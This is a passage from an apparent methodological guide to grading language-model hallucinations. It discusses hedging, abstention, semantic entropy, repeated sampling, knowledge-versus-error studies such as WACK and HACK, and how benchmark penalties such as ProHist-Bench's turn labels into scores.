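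A request for clarification counts as not attempted, but human graders can get this wrong. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with the key name removed. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The two raters marked as incorrect many replies that only asked for the missing name. Because both made the same mistake, their high agreement hid it. A later audit reclassified 247 clarification requests and refusals as abstentions.

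The "Hedged" column in the SimpleQA Verified results can also be misleading. It gives the share of questions a model did not attempt, which is 64.5% for Claude Opus 4. An answer such as C hedges in the ordinary sense, but it isn't included in that column because it counts as attempted and incorrect.

### Whether doubt changes the kind of error

The argument for exempting hedged errors has two premises and a conclusion:

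1. A hallucination presents something as fact.
2. A hedged answer does not present its content as fact.
3. Therefore, a hedged wrong answer is not a hallucination.

Kim and colleagues take this position, and they count both "I don't know" and low-confidence guesses such as "I am not sure but maybe" as expressed uncertainty. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) defend it most fully in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They compare the model to a doctor, whom patients trust for separating a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis, not for knowing everything. They describe a wrong answer with a suitable hedge as "a hypothesis offered for consideration".

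Hedging also has a practical advantage over refusing. Suppose a model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. If it states them all flatly, it hallucinates 40 times. If it refuses them all, the user loses 60 correct answers. If it hedges them all, the user still gets the 60 correct answers, and the 40 wrong ones aren't presented as fact. In a simulation with a typical confidence signal, Yona and colleagues found that cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% through refusals alone meant withholding 52% of the correct answers.

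The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first is a choice of definition, and graders who count every mismatch as a hallucination reject it. A grader who accepts it can still mark C incorrect without calling it a hallucination, because hedging doesn't make an answer right. The second premise is more doubtful, because a hedge may cover only part of an answer, carry no information, or report someone else's belief.

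In this longer constructed answer, the hedge covers only the first sentence: "I believe a naval surgeon discovered the worm. Edwin Thackersley found it in Alexandria in 1848, while examining a dead stoker, and sent a sketch to the Admiralty." The second sentence states several invented details as fact, and a grader who labels the whole answer as hedged would miss them. A hedge can also fail to cover an invention in the same sentence. "Perhaps Edwin Thackersley discovered it" expresses doubt about who made the discovery but assumes that Thackersley existed, so a reader might still look for him. Yona and colleagues limit their argument to short factual answers and suggest that longer ones could express doubt about a specific detail, such as a date.

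A blanket disclaimer, such as "I may make mistakes" at the start of every answer, is an even clearer counterexample, because the second premise, taken literally, would exempt every error. Yona and colleagues reject such an exemption because uniform hedging gives no information about any particular answer. If a model is right 60% of the time and gives 60% confidence for every answer, its stated confidence is accurate on average, but nobody can tell which answers to check. Graders should therefore ignore any warning that appears regardless of the question.

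Kim and colleagues go by the wording of a hedge alone. Yona and colleagues are stricter and require the hedge to reflect the model's actual uncertainty, meaning how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. A grader with only one answer can't check this.

*HalluScore* counts answers that say "many people believe" as factual hallucinations. This rule is compatible with the second premise if a hedge has to express the model's own uncertainty. The phrase reports what other people think without asserting the belief or expressing the model's own doubt, and a reader may well take it as support for the belief. The rule is too strict when the belief is correct. *HalluScore* lists no exception for correct answers, whereas the SimpleQA judge accepts "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure". A better rule would be to check, as a separate claim, whether people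 hold the reported belief. For example, the grader should check whether anyone dates Bilharz's discovery to 1861 if a model writes that many people do.

The argument from doubt therefore works for answer C, where one hedge clearly applies to one claim, but not as a general rule for whole answers of several sentences.

### How much a hedge tells the reader

Hedges carry some information about whether an answer is right. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports how often two models were right when they answered from their own knowledge, grouped by the hedge they used.

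| Wording | Qwen: share correct | Llama: share correct |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| No hedge word | 58.7% | 61.1% |

Qwen used no hedge word in 67% of its answers, and about two in five of those were wrong. A reader who checked the "not sure" answers first would find many errors but would still have these left to find.

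Sadi and colleagues found that hedging was a weaker sign of error in models that were not told to express doubt. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but 75.3% of all wrong answers had no hedge. Removing the key name from the question raised the error rate among attempted answers from 39.1% to 52.0%, because the models had to guess who the question was about. But they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to these questions, compared with 22.3% for the full versions, a difference that could be due to chance. Exempting hedged errors would therefore remove only about a quarter of these models' errors, and the rest would still include both wrong dates and inventions.

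### How instructions change the label

A model's instructions can determine whether it hedges a wrong answer. In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman asked for brief answers to discourage speculative explanations, but a model could comply by leaving out "I am not sure" and giving only the year. Their rule would then classify C as a factual hallucination instead of an error, even though the model's certainty about the date would be the same.

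Nobody has measured how much this raised the published rates. Length alone doesn't explain them. GPT-5 averaged 7.9 words per answer and had the lowest factual hallucination rate, while o3 averaged 5.2 words and had a rate of 80.05%. Short answers can also express doubt if the prompt includes an instruction to do so. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses two prompts that limit the answer to one sentence, one of which also includes an instruction to convey any uncertainty by hedging precisely. Running *HalluScore* with both kinds of prompt would show how many of the hallucinations it counts are due to the instructions.

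Kim and colleagues tested other questions in different wordings and classified the ones the model missed. When the prompt invited "I don't know", the share of missed questions that the model never got right and never expressed doubt about fell from 36% to 4%. The share it got right under some other wording barely changed, from 62% to 64%. The instruction thus changed the label on many errors without showing that the model knew more. These figures overstate the effect on any single answer, because a question the model never got right changed label if the model expressed doubt in even one version.

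To estimate how often people read unmarked errors, graders should prompt the model with the instructions people normally give. If they want to find out whether the model can recognise its own doubtful answers, they should explicitly invite it to express doubt.

### Recording doubt

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) acknowledges that the categories correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are incomplete, because models can also signal doubt by hedging, leaving out details or asking questions. Under a rule in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), a wrong answer that is vague or non-committal is incorrect but not a hallucination, whereas a wrong name, date or number is a hallucination. This rule is useful for an answer such as "some time in the eighteenth century" but less clear for C, which is both non-committal and specific.

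*Cortex* has a similar gap. Its description of the "not attempted" grade includes uncertainty, but the judge's prompt mentions only answers that admit ignorance, refuse or are too vague.

Graders can avoid disputes over such answers by asking the model to state its confidence as a number. Wei and colleagues had models give their best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. If a model is well calibrated, about 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are right. The models from 2024 were right more often when they stated higher confidence, but their stated confidence was consistently too high. A grader could decide beforehand to count a wrong answer as a guess if its stated confidence is below 50%. This cutoff is arbitrary, but it applies equally to every answer.

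A confidence score reported separately doesn't replace the answer's wording in grading, because ordinary users never see the score. If a model writes "Bilharz discovered it in 1861" and reports 30% confidence only when a grader asks, the answer still gives the reader no warning. To measure what the reader sees, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* has several judge models rate the confidence of a sentence from 0 to 100 by its wording alone. The judges must not use their own knowledge of the subject, because a judge that knows the correct date is 1851 might rate "perhaps 1861" as less confident than "perhaps 1851".

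People who classify the wording by hand need a list of examples. Sadi and colleagues count "I think" and "might" as hedges but group "likely" with plain statements, while *Don't Pick a Winner* groups "likely" with "I believe". The two raters in *Wrong with Confidence* first had a Cohen's kappa of 0.498, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After they reread the definitions and scored the answers again, they agreed completely.

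The table records doubt claim by claim for the constructed story about the naval surgeon.

| Claim | Label | Hedge that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| A naval surgeon discovered the worm | Contradicted | "I believe" |
| Edwin Thackersley existed | Fabricated | None |
| He found the worm in Alexandria in 1848, while examining a dead stoker | Fabricated | None |
| He sent a sketch to the Admiralty | Fabricated | None |

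A grader who accepts the argument from doubt would exempt only the first claim, and one who rejects it would count all four.

### Scoring whether an answer was appropriate

A grader can ask whether an answer was appropriate to what the model could know, as well as whether it was correct. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) measure this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* with 3,000 questions, 750 in each of four categories. They chose questions that models should be unable, or unlikely to be able, to answer.

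| Category | What the questions ask about | Answers that were correct and unhedged |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated entities | People, organisations, places, concepts and works that don't exist | 0%, since none can be correct |
| Recent events | Events after the model's training data ends | 4.8% |
| Obscure facts | True but rarely mentioned facts, including historical ones | 23.6% |
| Withheld values | A detail removed from a document in the prompt | 0%, since none can be correct |

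Şenol and colleagues argue that grading only for correctness can't distinguish a model that invents an answer from one that declines, because neither gives the right answer. If a question asks about an institute that never existed, for example, the only appropriate response is to withhold or qualify the answer. They add that declining a question about a drug interaction is much safer than inventing a dose.

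One grading scheme sorts responses into abstentions, hedged answers, unhedged correct answers and unhedged wrong answers, then calculates three scores from 0 to 1. *R* is the share of responses that abstain or hedge. *F* is 1 minus the share that are unhedged wrong answers. *K* measures how closely the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy on the questions it answered without hedging. The overall score is 0.30*R* + 0.45*F* + 0.25*K*.

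The 14 models in the main analysis had overall scores from 0.31 (GPT-4o mini) to 0.81 (Claude 5 Sonnet). Claude 5 Sonnet had *R* = 0.74, *F* = 0.84 and *K* = 0.86. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained or hedged more often (*R* = 0.86) but came second because its stated confidence matched its accuracy less well (*K* = 0.58).

Şenol and colleagues put the missing details back into some of the documents to check whether poor reading explained the low scores. The models then answered 99.2% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.4-mini answered all 259 but came twelfth overall, with a score of 0.41. The high accuracy also shows that the models weren't refusing every question about a document. The other three categories have no matching set of answerable questions, so a high score in those categories may partly reflect excessive caution.

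The formula itself rewards caution. Leaving *K* aside, an abstention or a hedged answer adds 0.75 points, an unhedged correct answer 0.45 and an unhedged wrong answer nothing, before dividing by the number of responses. If the question about the worm were in the set, C and E would both score higher than an unhedged, correct "Theodor Bilharz, 1851". This makes sense for questions about an institute that doesn't exist, but much less for questions about obscure facts, since the models could sometimes answer those correctly.

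The labels are also less reliable than a reader might assume from the precise scores. Şenol and colleagues used a program with fixed rules to sort the responses, then had two people label a sample of 560. The two people agreed closely (kappa 0.913), but the program's kappa against the final human labels was only 0.414. It recognised hedges poorly and made the models look less cautious than they were. Its kappa rose to 0.667 when it only had to separate abstentions and hedges from unhedged answers. With the human labels, the same four Claude models had the highest scores in the sample, and no model moved more than three places. The study is therefore better evidence for the broad ranking than for how often any model hedged.

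## Testing whether the model knew the answer

A grader who marks "Theodor Bilharz discovered it in 1861" as wrong can't tell why the model gave that date. The model may never have learned the correct date, it may have learned 1861 from a bad source, or it may have learned 1851 and failed to produce it this time.

The cause of a wrong answer matters when fixing the model. A reference work can supply a date the model never learned, but it may be unnecessary if the model gives the correct date when the question is reworded. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* describes a model that can answer where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A grader who asked only the second question would wrongly conclude that the model had never learned the fact.

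Researchers look for the cause of a wrong answer by asking the question again, in the same words or different ones. When they say a model "knows" a date, they mean only that it gives the right date under conditions they have chosen. These conditions vary between researchers and considerably affect how much a model seems to know.

### Two meanings of "self-consistent"

Gao and colleagues define hallucination as plausible and self-consistent content without a factual basis, where "self-consistent" means that the parts of one answer fit together. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses "self-consistent error" for a wrong answer that the model repeats each time it gets the question.

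Coherence and stability across repeated attempts are separate properties. The invented story of the naval surgeon Edwin Thackersley is coherent, but a second attempt might name a different surgeon. A model could also reply every time that Bilharz, born in 1825, discovered the worm in 1851 at the age of 40, a stable answer that contradicts itself because those dates make him 25 or 26.

### Asking the same question ten times

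A model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With greedy decoding, it always chooses the most probable token. A setting called temperature lets the model sometimes choose less probable tokens, so the same question can get different answers. Each attempt needs a new conversation, because otherwise the model's input would include its earlier answers.

The counts below are made up. Each row shows ten answers to the question of when Bilharz discovered the worm, including the one the grader marked wrong.

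| Ten answers | What they suggest | What else could cause them |
|---|---|---|
| 1851 nine times, 1861 once | The model knows the date and slipped | A high temperature that let in an improbable token, or a question with so few possible answers that guesses are often right |
| Ten different wrong dates | The model has no date to give and guesses | A stored date that this wording doesn't bring out |
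| 1861 ten times | The model learned a false date | A guess that always comes out the same, a low temperature, or a mistake in the reference answer |

The first pattern is fairly strong evidence that the model knew a date, since it is unlikely to guess the same correct year nine times by luck. It would be weak evidence for a yes-or-no question, because a model that answers "yes" to everything it doesn't know would be right all ten times if the correct answer was yes.

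Ten different dates are harder to interpret. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) treats incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model has no stable answer. That inference is reasonable, but the model may still have some knowledge of the right date. A model that gives the right date, 1851, one time in five will miss it in all ten attempts about 11% of the time, and one that gives it one time in ten will do so about 35% of the time.

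A repeated wrong answer is the easiest pattern to misread because it can have more than one cause. If a model answers "1861" ten times, its training data may contain a misprint, but the wording of the question may also reliably mislead it. Kim and colleagues compare the second case to the trick question "how many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know that Noah built the ark.

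Rewording the question helps to separate these explanations. Kim and colleagues call a fact accessible if the model answers any version of the question correctly. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each question and found that about ten were enough, because the labels from ten agreed well with those from all 30 (Cohen's kappa of about 0.8). Testing more paraphrases can only move facts from inaccessible to accessible, so the share of facts that seem inaccessible is always an upper limit on the true share.

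Saying that a model knew the answer if at least one paraphrase of the question got it right is a generous standard. Among the questions that met it, the median share of paraphrases that got a right answer was only 17% for Gemma 3 12B and 13% for Llama 3.1 8B. Success rates this low are weak evidence that the models knew the answers.

### Measuring how much the answers vary

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, quantified how much a model's answers to the same question varied. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. To compare two answers, they used a language model to check whether each implied the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do.

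Semantic entropy is then

SE = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i* and ln is the natural logarithm. This is the simpler of two versions, for models that don't reveal their probabilities. The main version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, and the two performed similarly.

| Ten answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1851 nine times, 1861 once | −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) | 0.33 |
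| Ten different wrong dates | −10 × (0.1 × ln 0.1) | 2.30 |
| 1861 ten times | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 |
| 1851 ten times | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 |

A high value is a sign that the answers are arbitrary, and a grader can calculate it without a reference answer. But the last two rows have the same value, even though one model is always wrong and the other is always right. The first row also has a low value, so the method probably wouldn't flag the question, even though the answer the grader saw was wrong.

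Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of models and question sets. On average, a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a measure that treats every difference in wording as a difference in meaning. The models, which included Llama 2 and Falcon, are now several generations old.

The grouping can wrongly separate dates that agree. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and so wrongly classified the model as uncertain. For historical questions, graders should decide beforehand whether a year and a full date within it count as the same answer.

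Longer answers need an extra step, because a second attempt at a biography may cover different events. Farquhar and colleagues divided 21 biographies by GPT-4 into 150 claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. A grader could check Bilharz's supposed pamphlet the same way, by asking the model several times where he described the worm for English readers. If the model gives a new title each time, it is probably making the titles up.

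### Wrong answers that never change

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception. They use "confabulation" only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Kim and colleagues use the same word for a confident error that no rewording corrects, whether the wrong answers vary or not. A model that wrongly answers "1861" every time, however the question is worded, is therefore confabulating according to Kim and colleagues but not Farquhar and colleagues.

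Tan and colleagues measured how common the unchanging errors are. They took each wrong greedy answer, sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5, and called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more.

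Semantic entropy did not reliably detect self-consistent errors. The chance that it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one was 82% to 92% for errors that varied between samples, but only 36% to 54% for self-consistent errors, where random guessing would score 50%. This follows almost directly from the definition, since answers that all agree have an entropy of zero. Tan and colleagues also tested methods that don't depend on agreement between samples, including classifiers that use the model's internal activity, and these also performed worse on self-consistent errors.

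A second model helps detect errors, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Adding signals from a second model improved detection for all four models tested. Graders with a reference answer can already find the error, so for them agreement between models is mainly a reason to recheck the reference.

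More recent results also support this. Kim and colleagues tested seven uncertainty-based detectors. When the prompts invited "I don't know", the detectors missed 50.4% of the confident errors that no wording corrected, compared with 35.9% of those that some wording corrected. The errors that no wording corrected aren't limited to repeated answers, so they are only indirect evidence about repeated answers.

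### Bringing out errors despite knowledge

Agreement between answers is weak evidence of whether a model could have given the right one. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) checked for that ability directly in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, with a method called WACK, for "Wrong Answers despite having Correct Knowledge". They tested three small models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two general question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The figures here are from the 2025 revision.

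The researchers first tested what each model knew. The model was given three sample questions with correct answers, followed by the real question, which it answered six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. If none of the six answers contained the reference answer, the researchers labelled the question HK−, meaning a hallucination without the knowledge. If all six did, they counted the fact as known. They set aside the other questions.

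*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a later study, used the same test. Llama got 66.0% of the TriviaQA questions right all six times and 30.6% wrong all six times. For Natural Questions, the shares were 30.8% and 64.4%. No model gave a mix of right and wrong answers on more than about 5% of questions.

In the second step of WACK, the researchers asked each model the questions it knew again, with one of four kinds of text in front:

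- **Truthful:** an instruction to be accurate, such as "Deliver answers that are both truthful and exact."
- **Persona:** a request for help in the voice of a particular character, such as an anxious grandmother.
- **Alice-Bob:** a story with spelling mistakes about a weak student who needs only half marks to pass a hard test.
- **Snowballing:** three sample questions with wrong answers, such as helium for the element with the symbol H.

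If the model now gave a wrong answer, the label was HK+, meaning that the model hallucinated despite knowing the answer. The table shows the share of known questions where this happened.

| Model and questions | Truthful | Persona | Alice-Bob | Snowballing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 4.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 15.9% |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 5.3% | 4.9% | 6.2% | 10.6% |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 4.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 18.3% |
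| Gemma, Natural Questions | 8.2% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 23.5% |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 11.9% | 12.6% | 13.9% | 15.7% |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 9.7% | 12.5% | 12.3% | 21.8% |

The Truthful column is the most surprising. Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", it answered "Arctic fox". The high Snowballing rates are less troubling for ordinary use, since few people begin by giving a model three wrong answers.

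By this test, most errors came from missing knowledge. With the Persona prompts, Mistral made 918 errors on TriviaQA despite having the relevant knowledge (HK+) and 7,650 without it (HK−), so about 11% of its errors were HK+.

Simhi and colleagues argue that errors a model makes despite knowing the answer (HK+) and errors it makes because it doesn't know the answer (HK−) need different remedies. They added an instruction to be "entirely factual and precise" before 500 questions of each type. The instruction corrected between 9% and 51% of the HK+ errors, depending on the model and prompt, but no more than 3.2% of the HK− errors.

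Part of this difference follows from how the questions were chosen. By definition, the model answers an HK+ question correctly under another prompt, so almost any change of prompt should correct some of the wrong answers. The remedy is also nearly the same instruction as the Truthful prompts that produced some of these errors, so it may work mainly by giving the model another try.

*HACK* includes a check that depends less on wording. It compares a model's internal activity on right and wrong answers, then pushes the activity towards the pattern for right ones, a technique called steering. Steering adds no outside facts, so it should help only if the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of HK+ errors and 5% to 7% of HK− errors. This supports the distinction, although most errors of both types remained, and the model could evidently answer some questions labelled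 HK−.

A model with a 90% chance of being right on each attempt would still pass the six-answer test about half the time, so some HK+ errors may be ordinary variation rather than an effect of the new prompt. The knowledge test also used three sample questions, while all the altered prompts except Snowballing used one. When the WACK researchers changed such settings, the labels agreed about 93% of the time on average, but only about 80% with no sample questions. High agreement shows that the labels are stable, but they could still be wrong.

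### Facts that are stored but hard to reach

A model that fails to answer a question correctly six times may still have stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tests for this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers show the model the passage that comes just before a fact and ask it to complete the sentence or answer a question. They count the fact as stored if the model gets more than half of eight answers right on either task.

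Their standard for knowing a fact is much stricter. Without the passage, the model must answer each of four questions correctly more than half the time. Two of the questions test the fact in reverse. For Bilharz, one question might be who discovered the schistosomiasis worm, and its reverse might be which parasite Bilharz discovered.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall a quarter to a third of them. When the models could reason before answering, they still couldn't recall about 11% to 12%. The smaller Gemma 3 models had stored fewer facts. The smallest, with 1 billion parameters, was missing 85% of them, and the 27-billion-parameter version was missing 23%.

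Gemini 3 Pro had the most trouble recalling facts about obscure subjects. It had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. But it could directly recall only 63.3% of the stored obscure facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones. A large model's wrong answer about a minor treaty or a provincial scholar is therefore weaker evidence of missing knowledge than it seems.

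These results suggest that an HK− label is poor evidence that a large model lacks a fact, since the label means only that the model failed six attempts with one wording. The Wikipedia results also have limits, because the preceding passage might help a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. A model is also less likely to have stored a date that appears only in a parish history than a fact on Wikipedia.

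### Wrong with certainty

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for HK+ errors that the model made with high certainty, which they call CHOKE ("Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence"). They measured certainty from the model's probabilities, so it may not match how much doubt the model expresses in its answer.

The study measured the model's certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token of the answer, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, it used equal numbers of right and wrong answers and chose the threshold that produced the fewest mistakes in total, counting both wrong answers rated certain and right answers rated uncertain.

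Between 10% and 40% of the errors made despite knowing the answer were classed as high-certainty. These errors also recurred more than chance would predict. Under two different prompts, the sets of TriviaQA questions on which Llama made high-certainty errors overlapped by 27% by the first-token measure, compared with under 4% for random sets of its errors. Methods that tell a model to abstain when it is uncertain left many of these errors in place.

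"Certain" overstates the model's confidence in some of these cases. In one test of Mistral, the best threshold was a probability of 0.5, so an answer just above that counted as certain. The first-token measures also work poorly for dates. Some models write numbers one digit at a time, and "1861" and "1851" begin with the same digit, so the first token can have a high probability even when no single year does. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it compares whole answers. But the formula printed in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* gives every group of answers equal weight, so its values don't match those in the table above.

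*HACK* places these errors in a broader scheme with two axes, knowledge and certainty.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the knowledge (HK+) | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model lacks the knowledge (HK−) | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The group names can mislead. An answer in the "informed hedging" group need not contain a hedge, and an "uninformed guess" may be a false fact the model memorised from its training data. A model that answers "1861" ten times because of a misprint in that data would be in the "uninformed guess" group, although it isn't guessing.

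For this study, the researchers dropped the Snowballing prompt and added ordinary requests for help, which human raters judged to be neutral. With these requests, models made HK+ errors on 3.7% to 10.6% of the questions they knew. Depending on the model and measure, 9% to 43% of the HK+ errors counted as certain. Mistral's two rates on Natural Questions suggest that it was wrong and certain on roughly 4% of the questions it knew. The researchers wrote all the prompts to produce these errors, so the rates may differ in ordinary conversations.

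### Whether the cause should decide the label

Simhi and colleagues call any answer that differs from the reference a hallucination, whether the model lacked the fact (HK−) or had it (HK+). "Arctic fox" is a hallucination by this definition but a knowledge error under a rule based on content.

An error's cause and content also vary independently. The table uses constructed answers to the question "Who discovered the schistosomiasis worm, and when?"

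| | Wrong detail about something real | Something that does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| HK− | "Bilharz, 1861", from a model that never gives the right answer | "Edwin Thackersley, 1848", from a model that never gives the right answer |
| HK+ | "Bilharz, 1861", from a model that was right six times before | "Edwin Thackersley, 1848", from a model that was right six times before |

If the cause decided the label, identical answers would get different labels, which nobody could assign from the text alone.

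Even a model's internal activity doesn't reliably show whether it knew the answer. In the WACK study, a simple classifier used this activity to sort answers into correct answers, errors made despite knowing the answer (HK+), and errors made from not knowing it (HK−). With the milder prompts, it was right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. The labels also don't transfer between models. When two models both knew a set of facts, their HK+ errors overlapped by only 10% to 36%.

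Some errors can't be classified by whether the model knew the answer. Suppose a model correctly answers "Bilharz, 1851" but also cites a pamphlet that doesn't exist. The model couldn't have known a correct title for it, so the six-answer test doesn't apply to the pamphlet. The grader can still check whether the title changes when the model is asked again.

The cause of an error is therefore better recorded separately, alongside a label based on the text. The record should name the test, for example "right in none of six attempts with one wording", because the knowledge needed to avoid the same error might count as accessible under Kim and colleagues' rule and as missing under WACK's. Someone improving the model can then use the recorded cause without changing what the other labels mean.

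### When the extra sampling is worth its cost

Sampling the model ten more times doesn't help an editor decide whether to print an answer, because a wrong date has to be removed whatever caused it. Nor does it help a teacher marking an essay or a customer comparing the accuracy of two models.

Sampling is worth doing when the result would change what someone does next. A developer could use it to choose between adding documents and changing the instructions, and a researcher needs it before claiming that a model lacks knowledge of a period or region.

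Testing one large model on all the questions in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* costs about $500, and the WACK experiments took two to four weeks on one graphics processor. A grader can do much less by retesting only the questions the model got wrong. If a model gets 120 of 400 questions wrong, ten more attempts at each of those require 1,200 answers instead of 4,000. This misses questions that the model got right but would usually get wrong, so it can explain the errors but can't show how reliable the correct answers are.

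For the same money, asking a question once in each of ten wordings is probably better than asking it ten times in one wording. Kim and colleagues recommend about ten wordings, with greedy decoding or a low temperature. For historical questions, it makes sense to use two or three of the ten to ask about the fact in reverse, although the grader then has to mark those against a different reference answer. The record should include the wordings, the temperature and whether the model could reason before answering, since changing any of these can reveal that the model knows a fact it seemed to lack.

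## Turning the labels into scores

After labeling each answer, a grader has to combine the labels into scores that readers can use to compare models. Some benchmarks, such as Gao and colleagues' ProHist-Bench, add up points and subtract penalties. Others count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. With either method, two models that fail in very different ways can get the same score.

### Points minus penalties

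For each ProHist-Bench question, a judge model decides which criteria the answer meets and which penalties apply. Gao and colleagues then calculate

score = max(0, (points earned − penalty points) / points available)

The "max" turns any negative result into 0. The value of each criterion depends on the skill it tests.

| Skill | Points per criterion | Share of all criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Defining concepts | 2 | 9.2% |
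| Organising facts | 3 | 59.2% |
| Comparing periods | 3 | 1.6% |
| Reasoning from evidence | 4 | 6.7% |
| Overall evaluation | 1 | 2.9% |
| Bringing scholars' views together | 5 | 0.9% |
| Academic expression | 5 | 10.7% |
| Structure of a classical essay | 3 | 0.8% |
| Writing as a candidate of the period | 4 or 5 | 7.9% |

Bringing scholars' views together has one of the highest values per criterion, but so few criteria test it that the criteria testing facts have about 40 times as much total value.

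Graders deduct 5 points for an invented source or a misunderstood core concept. They deduct 3 points for a wrong era conversion, a missing citation or an ill-suited theory, and 1 point for colloquial language.

Suppose a question has 80 points available and an answer earns 24 of them. Without penalties, it scores 24/80 = 0.30. If it also loses 5 points for citing a source that doesn't exist and 3 points for converting an era name to the wrong year, it scores 16/80 = 0.20.

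A weaker answer that earns only 6 points and makes the same two errors would get −2/80, which the formula turns into 0. Any further inventions would not lower the score, which is already the same as for "I don't know".

This matters most on difficult questions, where models have few points to lose. Across the 18 models that Gao and colleagues tested, the average score, multiplied by 100, was 20.89 on general questions and 8.39 on hard ones. With 80 points available, 8.39 corresponds to fewer than 7 points, so the two errors in the example would cancel all the points earned by an answer at that level.

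The score also doesn't show what kind of error an answer contains. Two answers that each earn 24 points and lose 5 both score about 0.24, even if one cites a book that doesn't exist and the other misinterprets an examination title.

Each penalty is also a yes-or-no decision, so an answer with ten invented sources loses the same number of points as an answer with one. Further inventions might even raise the score, because criteria for reasoning from evidence are worth 4 points and call for concrete historical examples, and a judge that doesn't recognise an invented example could award points for it. Deducting 5 points for every invention wouldn't work well either, because ten would take off 50 points and reduce most answers to zero. It is simpler to leave the score unchanged and report the number of inventions next to it.

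The penalty for an invention also varies with the question. A fabricated source lowers the score by 0.125 if 40 points are available, but by only about 0.04 if 120 are. Questions that ask for historical reasoning average 36 criteria, while those that ask for the meaning of a term average 18. The same invention therefore tends to lower the score about half as much in a long piece of reasoning as in a definition, even though a reader may have more trouble finding it there.

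Essays written in the role of an examination candidate have much larger penalties. An essay loses 40 points for departing from the style of the period and 60 for breaking the examination rules. One rule forbade the characters of an emperor's name, and a real candidate could be disqualified for using them. These penalties are faithful to the period, but an essay loses twelve times as many points for one forbidden character as for an invented source, so essay scores should not be used to judge how truthful a model is.

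### Scores for models and historians

Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking did best on the three non-essay question types. Qwen scored 28.14 out of 100. Gao and colleagues give Gemini's score as 26.71 in one table and 29.29 in another. The higher figure is probably right, because Gemini scored above 27 on each of the three types. Eight models scored below 15, including Llama 4 Scout with 2.72, and a ninth failed the test altogether.

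About 20 history professors and doctoral students also took part. The table compares them with the two leading models. The models' scores are higher here than in the main results, possibly because the comparison used only some of the questions.

| | Terms | Facts | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historians from memory | 35.00 | 22.00 | 31.00 | 29.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 35.60 | 39.60 | 27.30 | 34.17 |
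| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 31.20 | 36.90 | 33.80 | 33.97 |
| Historians with reference works | 74.00 | 52.00 | 56.00 | 60.67 |

The models' advantage over historians working from memory comes mainly from factual questions. But the table doesn't show whether the two groups failed in the same way. A historian who can't remember a regulation may leave it out, while a model may make one up, and both could get the same total.

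A score of 34 also doesn't mean that 66% of an answer is false, because answers lose points for omissions too. Even historians with their books open missed almost 40% of the available points. Most of the models' losses likewise came from omissions. Gemini, for example, met only 26% of the criteria for organising facts, but its penalty rate was 5% or less for every skill.

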